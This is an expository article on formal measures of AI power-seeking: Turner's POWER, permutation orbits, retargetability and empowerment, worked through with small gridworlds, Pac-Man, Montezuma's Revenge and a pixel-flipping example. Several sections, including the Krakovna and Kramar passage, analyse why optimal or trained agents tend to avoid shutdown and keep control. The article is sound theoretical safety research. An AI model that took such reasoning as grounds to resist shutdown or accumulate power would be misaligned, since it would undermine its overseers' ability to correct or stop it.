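# How the choice of reward space changes which options count as powerful

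## Measuring power as success across many possible goals

Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with most things they might want, and being locked in a room takes power away because it hinders most of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, adopted this view from philosophy and used it to define a numerical measure of power for artificial agents. They wanted to study instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, including power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want to track how much power people keep as artificial systems take on more of their affairs. A natural way to measure power is to first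 choose a set of many possible goals, then work out how well the agent could do at each and average the results.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would probably prefer to own one, even with no bottle to open, and the choice is easy because owning a corkscrew takes nothing else away. If someone can have a corkscrew or a tin opener, but not both, the better choice depends on what they might come to want. If they do not know, they could list possible wants and see which tool serves more of them, but the result depends on how they write the list. A list that names forty wines and one soup favours the corkscrew, while a list that says only "a drink" and "a meal" favours neither tool. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a related general result: no notion of power that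 counts as useful for most final goals can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Some pairs cannot be ranked without information about the goals.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason to average over goals that nobody holds. Designers often specify the wrong goal and correct it later, so they would like the machine to remain able to pursue the right one. Turner penalised agents for changing their ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, and found that the agents behaved cautiously even when those goals were randomly generated.

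### States, policies and value

These measures are usually defined in a Markov decision process, a model of choices made one after another. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state.

A reward function gives the agent a goal. Turner and colleagues define it as a rule that assigns a number to each state, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A policy assigns an action to every state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 on the next step and 0.81 on the one after. A reward of 1 on every step forever, starting now, adds up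 to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. An agent with γ near 0 cares about almost nothing beyond the next step, but it becomes very patient as γ approaches 1.

The value of a policy from state s is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. The optimal value, written V\*(s), is the highest value that any policy achieves from s:

V\*(s) = max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

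The same sum can also be written in a way that shows why averaging over goals is manageable. Each policy produces a list of discounted visits, with one entry per state recording how often and how soon the agent will be there. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its state's reward. The world alone determines which lists are available from a state, and the goal determines only the rewards. The set of available lists therefore formally describes the agent's options at that state, and it stays the same when the goal changes.

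Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small deterministic world. The agent does not yet have a goal, and it can start by going to one of three places. The first is a dead end, a state it can never leave. The second is a left room with two states, where the agent can stay in the lower state as long as it likes but must return from the upper state to the lower one immediately. The third is a right room with two states, where the agent can stay in either or move between them. Each room also has an entrance that the agent passes through once.

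### From average optimal value to POWER

Averaging over goals requires a goal prior, a probability distribution over reward functions. The simplest is an IID reward prior, which draws the reward of each state independently from the same distribution, for instance evenly between 0 and 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, defines power in two passes. The first pass takes the power of a state s to be its average optimal value, E[V\*(s)], where E is the average over the goal prior. This is the average of how well the agent can do from s once it learns its goal.

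This first attempt has two faults. It gives the agent credit for the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control. Suppose state A is sure to pay 1 and then sends the agent somewhere that pays nothing for ever, while state B pays nothing now and leads to a place that pays 1/2 on every later step. At γ = 1/2 the average optimal value of A is 1 and that of B is 1/2, although everything worth having in A has happened by the time the agent could act. The other fault is that the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent adds up more and more of the future. The second pass repairs both:

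POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward, so A now scores 0 and B scores 1/2. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front is the reciprocal of that sum, so it undoes the growth and makes POWER a weighted average of future rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, whatever the discount factor.

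If rewards in the small world are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER in the dead end is 1/2, because the agent can only collect one reward forever and the average draw is 1/2. From either state of the right room, the agent can choose the better of two rewards, so POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

The lower state of the left room is more awkward. Call its reward a and the reward of the upper state b. If a is larger, the agent stays put and gets a on every step. If b is larger, it would like to stay up there but cannot, so it goes up and down and collects b, a, b, a. Either way it receives the larger of the two on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, and a on the steps between. The averages are 2/3 and 1/2, and weighting them by the discounted share of odd and even steps gives

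POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

An agent with γ near 0 counts little beyond the first step and gets close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the two kinds of step count equally and the figure falls toward 7/12, about 0.583. The table compares the two passes.

| γ | Average optimal value: dead end | Left room (lower state) | Right room | POWER: dead end | Left room (lower state) | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
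| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.79 | 6.50 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 50.00 | 58.29 | 66.50 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 |

The order is the same throughout. An IID prior gives every state the same expected present reward, so subtracting that reward cannot change the ranking here. Subtracting it can change the ranking under other priors, as states A and B showed.

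Turner and colleagues also prove that when an agent can move between two states in either direction with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A single step can therefore greatly reduce a patient agent's POWER only if the agent cannot quickly undo it.

### The expected best of n draws

The figures 1/2 and 2/3 are the start of a series. Take n independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest is below x only if all n are below x, which has probability xⁿ. The expected largest draw is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or

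n/(n + 1).

If a patient agent can choose freely among three resting places, its POWER is 3/4. With ten it is 10/11, and with a hundred it is 100/101. The gains shrink quickly: the second option adds 1/6, the third 1/12, and the hundredth about one ten-thousandth. In a world of n states with this prior, no state can have POWER above n/(n + 1). A state reaches that maximum if the agent can get from it to any state with certainty in one step and can stay wherever it arrives.

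In the right room the agent could also alternate between the two states, but this adds nothing to the expected maximum, because a mixture of the two rewards is never strictly better than settling on the higher one. Turner and colleagues call such a course of action dominated and leave it out of their comparisons. In the left room alternation does matter, because it is the agent's only way of getting the upper reward more than once.

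This all assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues admit that this assumption can give strange results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, for example, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. In their own example, going left leads to two final states that are both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomical number. By the n/(n + 1) rule, a perfectly informed, patient agent has POWER 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has not found the two hidden actions still has POWER 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right, where it knows how to reach only one final state. The ranking reverses even though the goals are the same. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy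 with the best one the agent knows about.

### How good, or how often best

POWER is defined for states. One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has more POWER on average. An action also has an optimality probability, which is the probability that it is optimal for a goal drawn from the prior. Unlike POWER, optimality probability depends only on which action is best for each goal, not on how much reward the agent can get.

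Suppose that in the same small world γ approaches 1, so that the agent cares only about where it ends up, and rewards are drawn evenly as before. Working through the possible orderings of the rewards gives each action's optimality probability: going right is optimal for about 47% of goals, going left for 29%, and entering the dead end for 24%. Their POWER values are 0.667, 0.583 and 0.5. The two measures rank the options in the same order, but the dead end has three quarters of the right room's POWER and is the best choice only about half as often. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next state, and each of the three actions is best for a third of goals. Optimality probability also depends on which other actions are available. Adding a fourth exit at the start lowers the three probabilities, while the POWER of the dead end stays at 1/2. In some worlds, the two measures rank a pair of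 actions in opposite orders.

Neither number is enough to predict what an agent would do to gain power. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help a person achieve many of their goals. The person still would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the formal model, such concerns are part of the reward function. Averaging over many reward functions measures how useful a position is across them, but does not identify which one the agent has.

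Empowerment is an older measure that leaves out goals. Salge and colleagues define it as the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, which is the most information its actions could carry into the future. In a world without chance, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The dead end therefore scores 0 bits, while the lower state on the left and both states on the right score 1 bit, however many steps one looks ahead. The awkward cycle lowers the left room's POWER somewhat but doesn't affect these scores. Turner and colleagues object that one must choose how far ahead to look, and they give an example in which the score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. They say measuring whole trajectories might help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do measure whole trajectories, and still find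 that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can go wrong. It may choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal, instead of one that would let them attain every goal they might hold. Even with goals left out, someone must still decide which states the sensors can distinguish.

### A prior that favours the dead end

The ranking in the table came from a prior that treats all states alike. Turner and colleagues point out that another prior can reverse it. Suppose the designer knows that the agent wants only to be in the dead end, so that state has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. The dead end now has POWER 1, the highest possible, and the right room has POWER 0, because an agent there can never reach the dead end. The dead end still offers no choice, but it scores well because the only goal under consideration is already met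 there.

This does not require certainty about the goal. If the goal is "the dead end and nothing else" with probability p, and the even IID prior applies otherwise, the POWER of the dead end is p + (1 − p)/2 and that of the right room is (1 − p) · 2/3. The dead end has more POWER when p exceeds 1/7. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the agent wanted to be switched off, and had no idea what it wanted otherwise, would have to rank the off state above both rooms. Only the starting state, from which the agent can still reach all three places, would score higher.

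One reply is that a prior meant to express ignorance should not single out a state. Tarsney therefore requires that any assignment of utilities to outcomes be exactly as likely as every reshuffling of it, and the IID prior meets this requirement. Turner and colleagues instead count the versions of a prior that come from permuting the states, which they call its orbit. Both approaches start from a list of things to permute, and drawing up that list already involves some decisions about what a goal can be.

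Those decisions involve four choices. The first is the reward domain, meaning what a reward can attach to. Turner and colleagues reward states. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) the reward depends on the state and the action together, Tarsney assigns utility only to final outcomes, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let a goal be any set of whole trajectories. The second choice is which features of its object a reward may depend on. If rewards can depend only on which room the agent is in, the two states on the right always have the same reward, so being able to choose between them adds nothing, and the right room's POWER drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The third is the distribution of the goals, which matters even when it favours no particular state. The n/(n + 1) rule holds for rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and under it a hundredth option adds only about 0.0001 to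 POWER. If large rewards are rare but enormous, that option can add much more. The fourth is the scale on which each goal is measured. Multiplying one reward function by a thousand leaves its optimal policies the same, so no optimality probability changes, but that one goal may then dominate the average from which POWER is calculated.

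## Counting reward functions by permuting them

A prior that favours the dead end makes the dead end powerful, so a general claim about power has to hold across many priors. Turner and colleagues make such claims about "most reward functions", which requires defining "most". If rewards can be any real numbers, infinitely many reward functions favour the dead end and infinitely many favour the right room, so counting them doesn't show which option most of them favour. Weighting them would mean choosing a prior. Turner and colleagues instead sort reward functions into finite groups, count within each group, and accept a ranking only when it holds in every group.

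Reward functions can be grouped by permutation. A permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be produced this way. Three states with three different rewards give an orbit of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 members, and ten states with ten different rewards give 3,628,800. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a claim about every orbit takes all reward functions into account.

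### Six versions of one goal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has only three endings. Going left leads straight into a ghost, which kills the player, while going right leaves a choice between eating a cherry and eating an apple. One possible goal assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. Permuting these values among the three endings gives an orbit of six goals, including the original.

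| Reward function | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version that favours death | 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| The same, death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| The same, death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| Other version that favours death | 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| The same, death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| The same, death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

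Two members give death the highest reward. In each of them, swapping the rewards of death and the cherry produces a member that gives the cherry the highest reward, and swapping the rewards of death and the apple produces one that gives the apple the highest reward. These four results are all different, so going right is best under four members and going left is best under two.

Any three different numbers would give the same count. Ties leave fewer arrangements in the orbit, but death is still the sole best ending in at most a third of them. The rewards 10, 0 and 0 have only three arrangements, one favouring death and two favouring survival. The rewards 10, 10 and 0 also have three, and death is never the sole best ending in any of them. If all three rewards are equal, the agent is indifferent. Any prior that meets Tarsney's reshuffling requirement must therefore give a probability of at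 least 2/3 to goals for which surviving is at least as good as dying, whatever it assumes about the size of the rewards.

### When one state's options contain a copy of another's

The same method works for priors. Permuting a prior changes which state has which distribution of rewards, and the orbit of a prior is the set of all its permuted versions. An IID prior treats every state alike, so its orbit has one member. Take two quantities f and g that depend on the prior, such as the POWER of two states. Turner and colleagues write

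f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g

when, in the orbit of every prior under consideration, at least as many members give f > g as give f < g. They compare this to a vote that f cannot lose. Members that give f = g abstain.

Whether a state wins such votes depends on its options. In the small world with a dead end and two rooms, an agent in the lower left state can only stay there or alternate between it and the upper left state. An agent in the lower right state can do the same on the right side, and can also move up once and stay there. Swapping the lower left state with the lower right, and the upper left with the upper right, turns every list of discounted visits available from the lower left state into one available from the lower right. Turner and colleagues then say that the lower right state's options contain a copy of the lower left state's. They allow only permutations that, like this swap, restore the original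 order when applied twice.

Their theorem concerns any two states s and s′. If the options at s contain a copy of the undominated options at s′ (those that are strictly best for some goal), then for every discount factor

POWER(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′).

If s also has an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false. The right room meets this condition because moving up and staying there is strictly best for some goals and has no counterpart on the left.

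To see why the theorem holds, suppose that some reward function R gives the left state a higher optimal value than the right one. Exchange the rewards of the paired states and call the result R′. Then

V\*(left, R′) ≤ V\*(right, R) < V\*(left, R) ≤ V\*(right, R′).

We assume the middle inequality. The last one holds because the right state has a copy of every option on the left, and each copy gives the same reward under R′ as the original gave under R. The first holds because the left options give only the rewards under R′ that their copies gave under R, and an agent in the right state could already choose the best of those copies. For example, let γ = 0.9, and let R give 1 to both states of the left room and 0 to everything else. Under R, the left state has value 10 and the right state has value 0, and R′ swaps these values.

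Averaging over a prior gives the same chain for POWER, since the exchange moves the present state's reward along with the rest. Every prior that favours the left state therefore has a partner that favours the right one. No two priors share a partner, because exchanging the rewards again recovers the original. So at least as many priors favour the right state as the left.

The small world has eight states, so the orbit of the prior that rewards only the dead end has eight members, each with a reward of 1 in a different state and 0 elsewhere. Only the original prior gives the dead end more POWER than the lower right state. The two priors that reward a state where an agent in the right room can stay give the lower right state more POWER. Under the other five, both have POWER 0.

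In the same orbit, two priors give the lower left room more POWER and two give the lower right room more. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many priors favor the right room as the left, so "most" can mean an even split. The orbit of the uniform IID prior contains only that prior, which gives the right room more POWER than the left. Turner and colleagues also warn that each ranking compares only two places, so the priors that rank the dead end below the left room need not be the ones that rank the left room below the right. In this example, none of the eight priors puts all three places in strict order.

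Requiring an exact copy is demanding, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment's transitions can prevent one. When neither state's options contain a copy of the other's, the theorem gives no ranking. The requirement is easier to meet as γ approaches 1, because only where the agent ends up matters. In the small world, the agent can stay for ever in four states: the dead end, the lower left state and both states on the right. Turner and Tadepalli prove that for at least three quarters of every orbit, avoiding the dead end is optimal for a fully patient agent. Under the uniform IID prior, the dead end was optimal for 24% of goals, just under the quarter that this result allows.

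Even where the theorem applies, an action can lead to more POWER for most priors without being optimal for most goals. In another of Turner and colleagues' worlds, going north keeps three endings within reach, and going north-east keeps two of those three. With a fully patient agent and uniform IID rewards, north leads to POWER 3/4 and north-east to 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of goals, because north is a longer route to the two endings that both moves can reach.

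### Equal weights within an orbit

Counting every member of an orbit equally is itself a way of weighting goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In the Pac-Man table, death would be the more probable choice if each of the two rows that favour it were more than twice as likely as each of the other four. Designers usually try to write a good reward function, so their goals are not random draws from an orbit. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find the members that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Counting permutations can't support or refute that claim, because it is about how well people specify goals.

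Thorstad calls this framework the Orbital Markov Model and objects to a different step. An argument that artificial agents will cause a catastrophe has to show that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A two-to-one majority of goals for some option does not establish how much power that option brings.

### Choosers that do not maximise

The Pac-Man count does not depend on the agent picking the best ending. Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal policy with any rule that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability of each set of outcomes. They write p(A | θ) for the probability of an outcome in A, and p(B | θ) for the probability of one in B. Here A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else whose parts can be swapped. Applying several rules to the six rows of the Pac-Man table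 gives these counts.

| Rule | Rows that favour death | Rows that favour survival | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest reward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest reward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick any ending at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Always pick death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst ending survives as often as one that seeks the best, since death has the lowest reward in two rows. The random chooser ignores its rewards and survives with probability 2/3 in every row. The satisficer accepts any ending that is good enough, which here means worth at least 3. When death is worth 10 or 5, one other ending also qualifies, so the satisficer is equally likely to live or die. When death is worth 0, it always lives.

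The "stubborn" chooser in the last row picks death whatever the rewards, so no permutation can change its choice. The other rules are retargetable from A to B. In the simple version of this property, a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Turner and Tadepalli prove that simple retargetability is enough for p(B | θ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ p(A | θ), where the count is now over permuted parameters. A random chooser meets the definition trivially, since it has no parameters that favour A.

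The parameter doesn't have to describe a goal. Another of the paper's choosers takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only when the number is 1. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers makes it survive, so it survives for five of the six values.

### Three conditions for a larger majority

Simple retargetability guarantees only that B does at least as well as A. For a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli define n-fold retargetability. Let Θ be the set of allowed parameters, so that when the parameters are reward functions, Θ is the goal space. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, one can choose n permutations that satisfy three conditions for all the allowed members of its orbit that favour A:

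1. Each permutation turns every such member into one that favours B.
2. The permuted members are still in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never give the same result, even when they start from different members.

Every orbit therefore has at least n times as many allowed members that favour B as favour A. Each permutation copies the group that favours A without shrinking it, because a permutation never maps two different parameters to the same one. Conditions 1 and 2 ensure that all n copies contain only allowed members that favour B, and condition 3 ensures that the copies don't overlap. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the allowed members in each orbit favour B. For the Pac-Man maximiser, n is 2. One permutation swaps death with the cherry, and the other swaps death with the apple.

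Turner and Tadepalli construct a case that shows why overlap matters. Their chooser dies in three of the six rows and survives in the other three. Either of two swaps turns any row where it dies into one where it survives. Applying each swap to the three rows where it dies gives six results, but these include each surviving row twice, so they don't show a two-to-one majority for survival.

The choice of goal space enters through condition 2. Suppose the Pac-Man designer allows only reward functions that value death above the cherry. Three of the six rows remain:

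| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Death now has the highest reward under two of the allowed reward functions, and another ending does under one. The game is the same and the agent still picks the highest reward, but swapping death with the cherry always gives a reward function outside the allowed set, and so does swapping death with the apple in the first row. The restriction reverses the ranking even though it doesn't involve the apple or require death to be the best ending.

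The argument can also work in a restricted goal space if enough permutations remain. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow only the reward functions that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which its actions in the states it visited were optimal. In the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would both fit. Permuting all the rewards of such a function could make it stop fitting the training, so they permute only the rewards of states the agent never visited in training.

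They then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal in the allowed set, and the reward of the shutdown state is swapped with that of a state the agent can revisit repeatedly. In their model the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, so a sufficiently patient agent now does better by staying on. If the agent can reach n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit, again leaving ties aside. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

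The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return to any training state from the new situation. Without the second assumption, the states worth returning to might be ones the agent saw in training, and swapping their rewards could take the goal outside the allowed set. To turn the count into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the allowed set. The equal weighting within orbits is then an assumption about how training works, which experiments could in principle test.

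### One game under three parameter spaces

Turner and Tadepalli apply the method to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They keep the game fixed and change what the parameters describe.

The first example uses rewards on pairs of states and actions. The player starts on a platform at the top of a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A greedy agent takes whichever first action has the highest reward, so it goes down only if "down" has the largest of the five rewards. When it does, swapping the reward for "down" with each of the other four in turn gives four different reward functions that favour another move. The agent is therefore 4-fold retargetable, and at least four fifths of each orbit, ties aside, favour a first move other than "down".

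The factor of four also holds for an agent that must learn the rewards by trial and error. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, the agent has 100 tries, picks an action at random on a fraction ε of them, and then settles on the action that looked best. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% when ε is 0.2.

Next they attach rewards to the final observation, which is the screen the player sees at step 1,000. The agent steers toward the reachable screen with the highest reward. O_leave is the set of screens that the player can reach only by leaving the first room, and O_stay is the set of all other reachable screens. O_leave is much the larger, because a player who leaves can see other rooms, more scores and more combinations of items. One can exchange the rewards of all the O_stay screens with those of an equally large block of O_leave screens, and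 then do the same with another block, until too few screens remain to fill one. This gives a factor of

n = |O_leave| / |O_stay|, rounded down.

If O_stay had 200 screens and O_leave had 100,000, at least 500 times as many members of each orbit would favour leaving as staying. The actual ratio may be larger, since a player can leave the room, come back, and finish on a screen that counts toward O_stay.

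Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the player will die unless the first move is "down". With rewards on state-action pairs, at least four fifths of each orbit still favour one of the fatal moves. With rewards on final screens, most of the orbit favours going down, because every other first move leaves only screens that follow an early death. The results differ because permuting the rewards of moves compares four fatal moves with one safe one, while permuting the rewards of screens compares the few that follow an early death with the many beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, and also less useful in practice. Rewards on whole observation histories would give another set of objects to permute.

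A designer is unlikely to write a separate reward for every screen. It is easier to assign one weight each to keys, swords, torches and amulets, and score the final screen by adding up the weights of the items the player holds. The permutations then rearrange four weights, so an orbit has at most 24 members. Permuting the screens instead would mostly give reward functions that no set of item weights can express.

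A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If all the weights are positive, swapping the key's weight with each of the other three makes an exact maximiser 3-fold retargetable. With four different weights, at least 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the items favour leaving. The guaranteed factor is now three, down from the ratio of the sizes of two huge sets of screens.

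For an agent that learns by reinforcement, Turner and Tadepalli argue only for simple retargetability, which means that the agent leaves the first room under at least 12 of the 24 permutations. Their learner can explore three rooms beyond the first and find a sword there. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping those two weights makes it leave for the sword. Both figures are lower bounds. Turner and Tadepalli also list an ending in which a player who leaves has both the sword and the key, which is worth more than the key alone under any positive weights. A learner that always found the best ending would therefore leave under all 24.

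The argument must exclude the goal that gives every item zero weight. No permutation changes that goal, and a learner that receives no reward tends to stay where it is, so including the goal would break even simple retargetability. The learner must also be able to find what lies outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built to explore games with rare rewards, to discover most of the level and to be highly retargetable. The older algorithm DQN scored zero in this game because it never reached the first key. Changing the item weights cannot affect an agent that never collects an item, so DQN stays in the first room under all 24 permutations.

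## Rewards over states, observations and whole histories

In Montezuma's Revenge, the ranking of the first moves depended on whether rewards were attached to moves or to final screens. That game has too many screens to list, but a small machine can have few enough possibilities to count. An agent first chooses "stop" or "go". It then makes three button presses, choosing 0 or 1 each time. After "stop", the screen stays blank whatever the agent presses. After "go", each press displays that button's number. The opening choice produces no screen, so the agent sees three screens in all. The machine is deterministic, and the agent knows how it works.

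If the reward depends only on the final screen, "stop" allows one ending, a blank screen, and "go" allows two, a screen showing 0 or a screen showing 1. Under an IID prior, each of the three endings is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "go" is best with probability 2/3. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected best reward among n endings is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 after "stop" and 2/3 after "go".

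The reward could instead depend on the observation history, the whole sequence of screens. "Stop" still allows only one history, three blank screens, while "go" allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, from 000 to 111. The probability that "go" is best and its expected best reward both rise to 8/9. The expected best reward for "stop" remains 1/2.

An action-observation history records the buttons as well as the screens. The eight possible button sequences after "stop" now count as separate histories, each with its own reward. "Go" still has eight histories, because the screens there already showed which buttons the agent pressed. Each choice is now best with probability 1/2 and has an expected best reward of 8/9. The table adds an intermediate case, in which the reward depends on the final screen and the last button.

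| What the reward depends on | Outcomes after "stop" | Outcomes after "go" | Probability that "go" is best | Expected best, "stop" | Expected best, "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 1 | 8 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Final screen and last button | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Action-observation history | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 8/9 | 8/9 |

The probabilities hold for any IID prior that rules out ties, and only the last two columns need the even spread. The machine is the same in every row. "Stop" reaches 8/9 in the last row because the goals there include sequences such as "press 0, then 1, then 1", which an agent can carry out just as well on a dead machine.

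### Why leaving out the actions creates the asymmetry

The agent has eight ways to press the buttons whichever opening it chooses. A rule that rewards observation histories must give all eight the same utility after "stop", since they all produce three blanks, but it can give them eight different utilities after "go". The value of "stop" therefore depends on a single random draw, while after "go" the agent can take the best of eight. One could write the same prior over action-observation histories by giving the eight "stop" histories one shared utility and drawing the "go" utilities independently. If the "stop" utilities are drawn independently too, "go" loses its advantage.

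The tie in the last row does not depend on an IID prior. Swapping the utilities of the eight "stop" histories with those of the eight "go" histories turns any utility function over action-observation histories that favours "stop" into one that favours "go", and vice versa. Each orbit therefore has as many members that favour "stop" as favour "go". Turner proved this for deterministic environments where every action leaves equally many action sequences to follow. Observations make no difference in these environments because the agent's actions already determine its path.

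In Turner's summary, the tendency to keep control is strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for rewards on states, and absent for utilities over action-observation histories. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability results apply to both histories and states, since either can serve as an outcome.

Turner also expected no interesting tendency over action-observation histories in stochastic environments, but did not prove it. A tendency can return if the machine is changed so that the screen shows random digits after "stop". The agent still has as many actions after "stop", but it cannot choose which history they produce. Each way of pressing the buttons now leads to a lottery over eight screen sequences, and its expected utility is the average of eight draws. The best of eight such averages is about 0.65, compared with 0.89 for the best of eight single draws after "go". "Go"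 is therefore best for more than nine goals in ten, even though the goals can depend on every button and every screen.

### Flipping pixels

In Turner's example, an agent sees an n × n image of black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it starts by flipping the first pixel, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it sees. If it starts with the second pixel, it can keep flipping whichever pixels it likes.

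With n = 100 the image has 10,000 pixels, so after its first step a living agent can produce 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories, while a dead one can produce only one. So in every orbit, at most one utility function in 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 strictly prefers to start with the first pixel. Under utilities over action-observation histories, neither start is favored, because 10,000⁴⁹ action sequences can follow each.

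The argument also works if the first pixel doesn't kill the agent but only restricts it to flipping one of two pixels on each later step. That leaves 2⁴⁹ histories, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and the larger set has room for about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of them. Turner rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ and so gives 10¹⁸² copies, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

For rewards on states, Turner shrinks the image to four pixels. The state shows the image, the time step and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever, so only that state affects its average reward. A dead agent has one possible final state, while Turner gives a living agent 16, one for each pattern of the four pixels. Turner concludes that at least 16/17 of every orbit favours survival.

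This count is twice what it should be. The agent must flip exactly one pixel on each step, so the number of white pixels alternates between even and odd. If the image starts all black, 50 flips leave it with zero, two or four white pixels, which allows 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 patterns. The guaranteed share is therefore 8/9. Giving the agent an action that flips nothing would make all 16 patterns reachable and restore Turner's figure.

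If the agent survives its first step, the same four pixels allow 4⁴⁹ observation histories, about 3 × 10²⁹. Each extra step multiplies that number by four but leaves the number of final patterns at 8. Turner attributes the difference to the structure of state rewards, under which a history's value is a discounted sum of its states' rewards and so cannot vary freely from one history to the next.

Turner warned on this basis that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans across all computable worlds, might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner with a random reward function. Turner later judged the analysis technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and training uses rewards to adjust a network, which need not adopt them as its goal.

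Chess illustrates what happens when outcomes get random rewards. A traditional chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. A reader of Turner's results described an experiment that replaced these scores with random numbers. Programs that searched deeper still beat those that searched less, and they tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more mobility. A position with more available moves gives the program more random scores to choose from, so its best score tends to be higher.

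### Rewards for actions

In many models, rewards depend on actions as well as states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers rewards that depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state.

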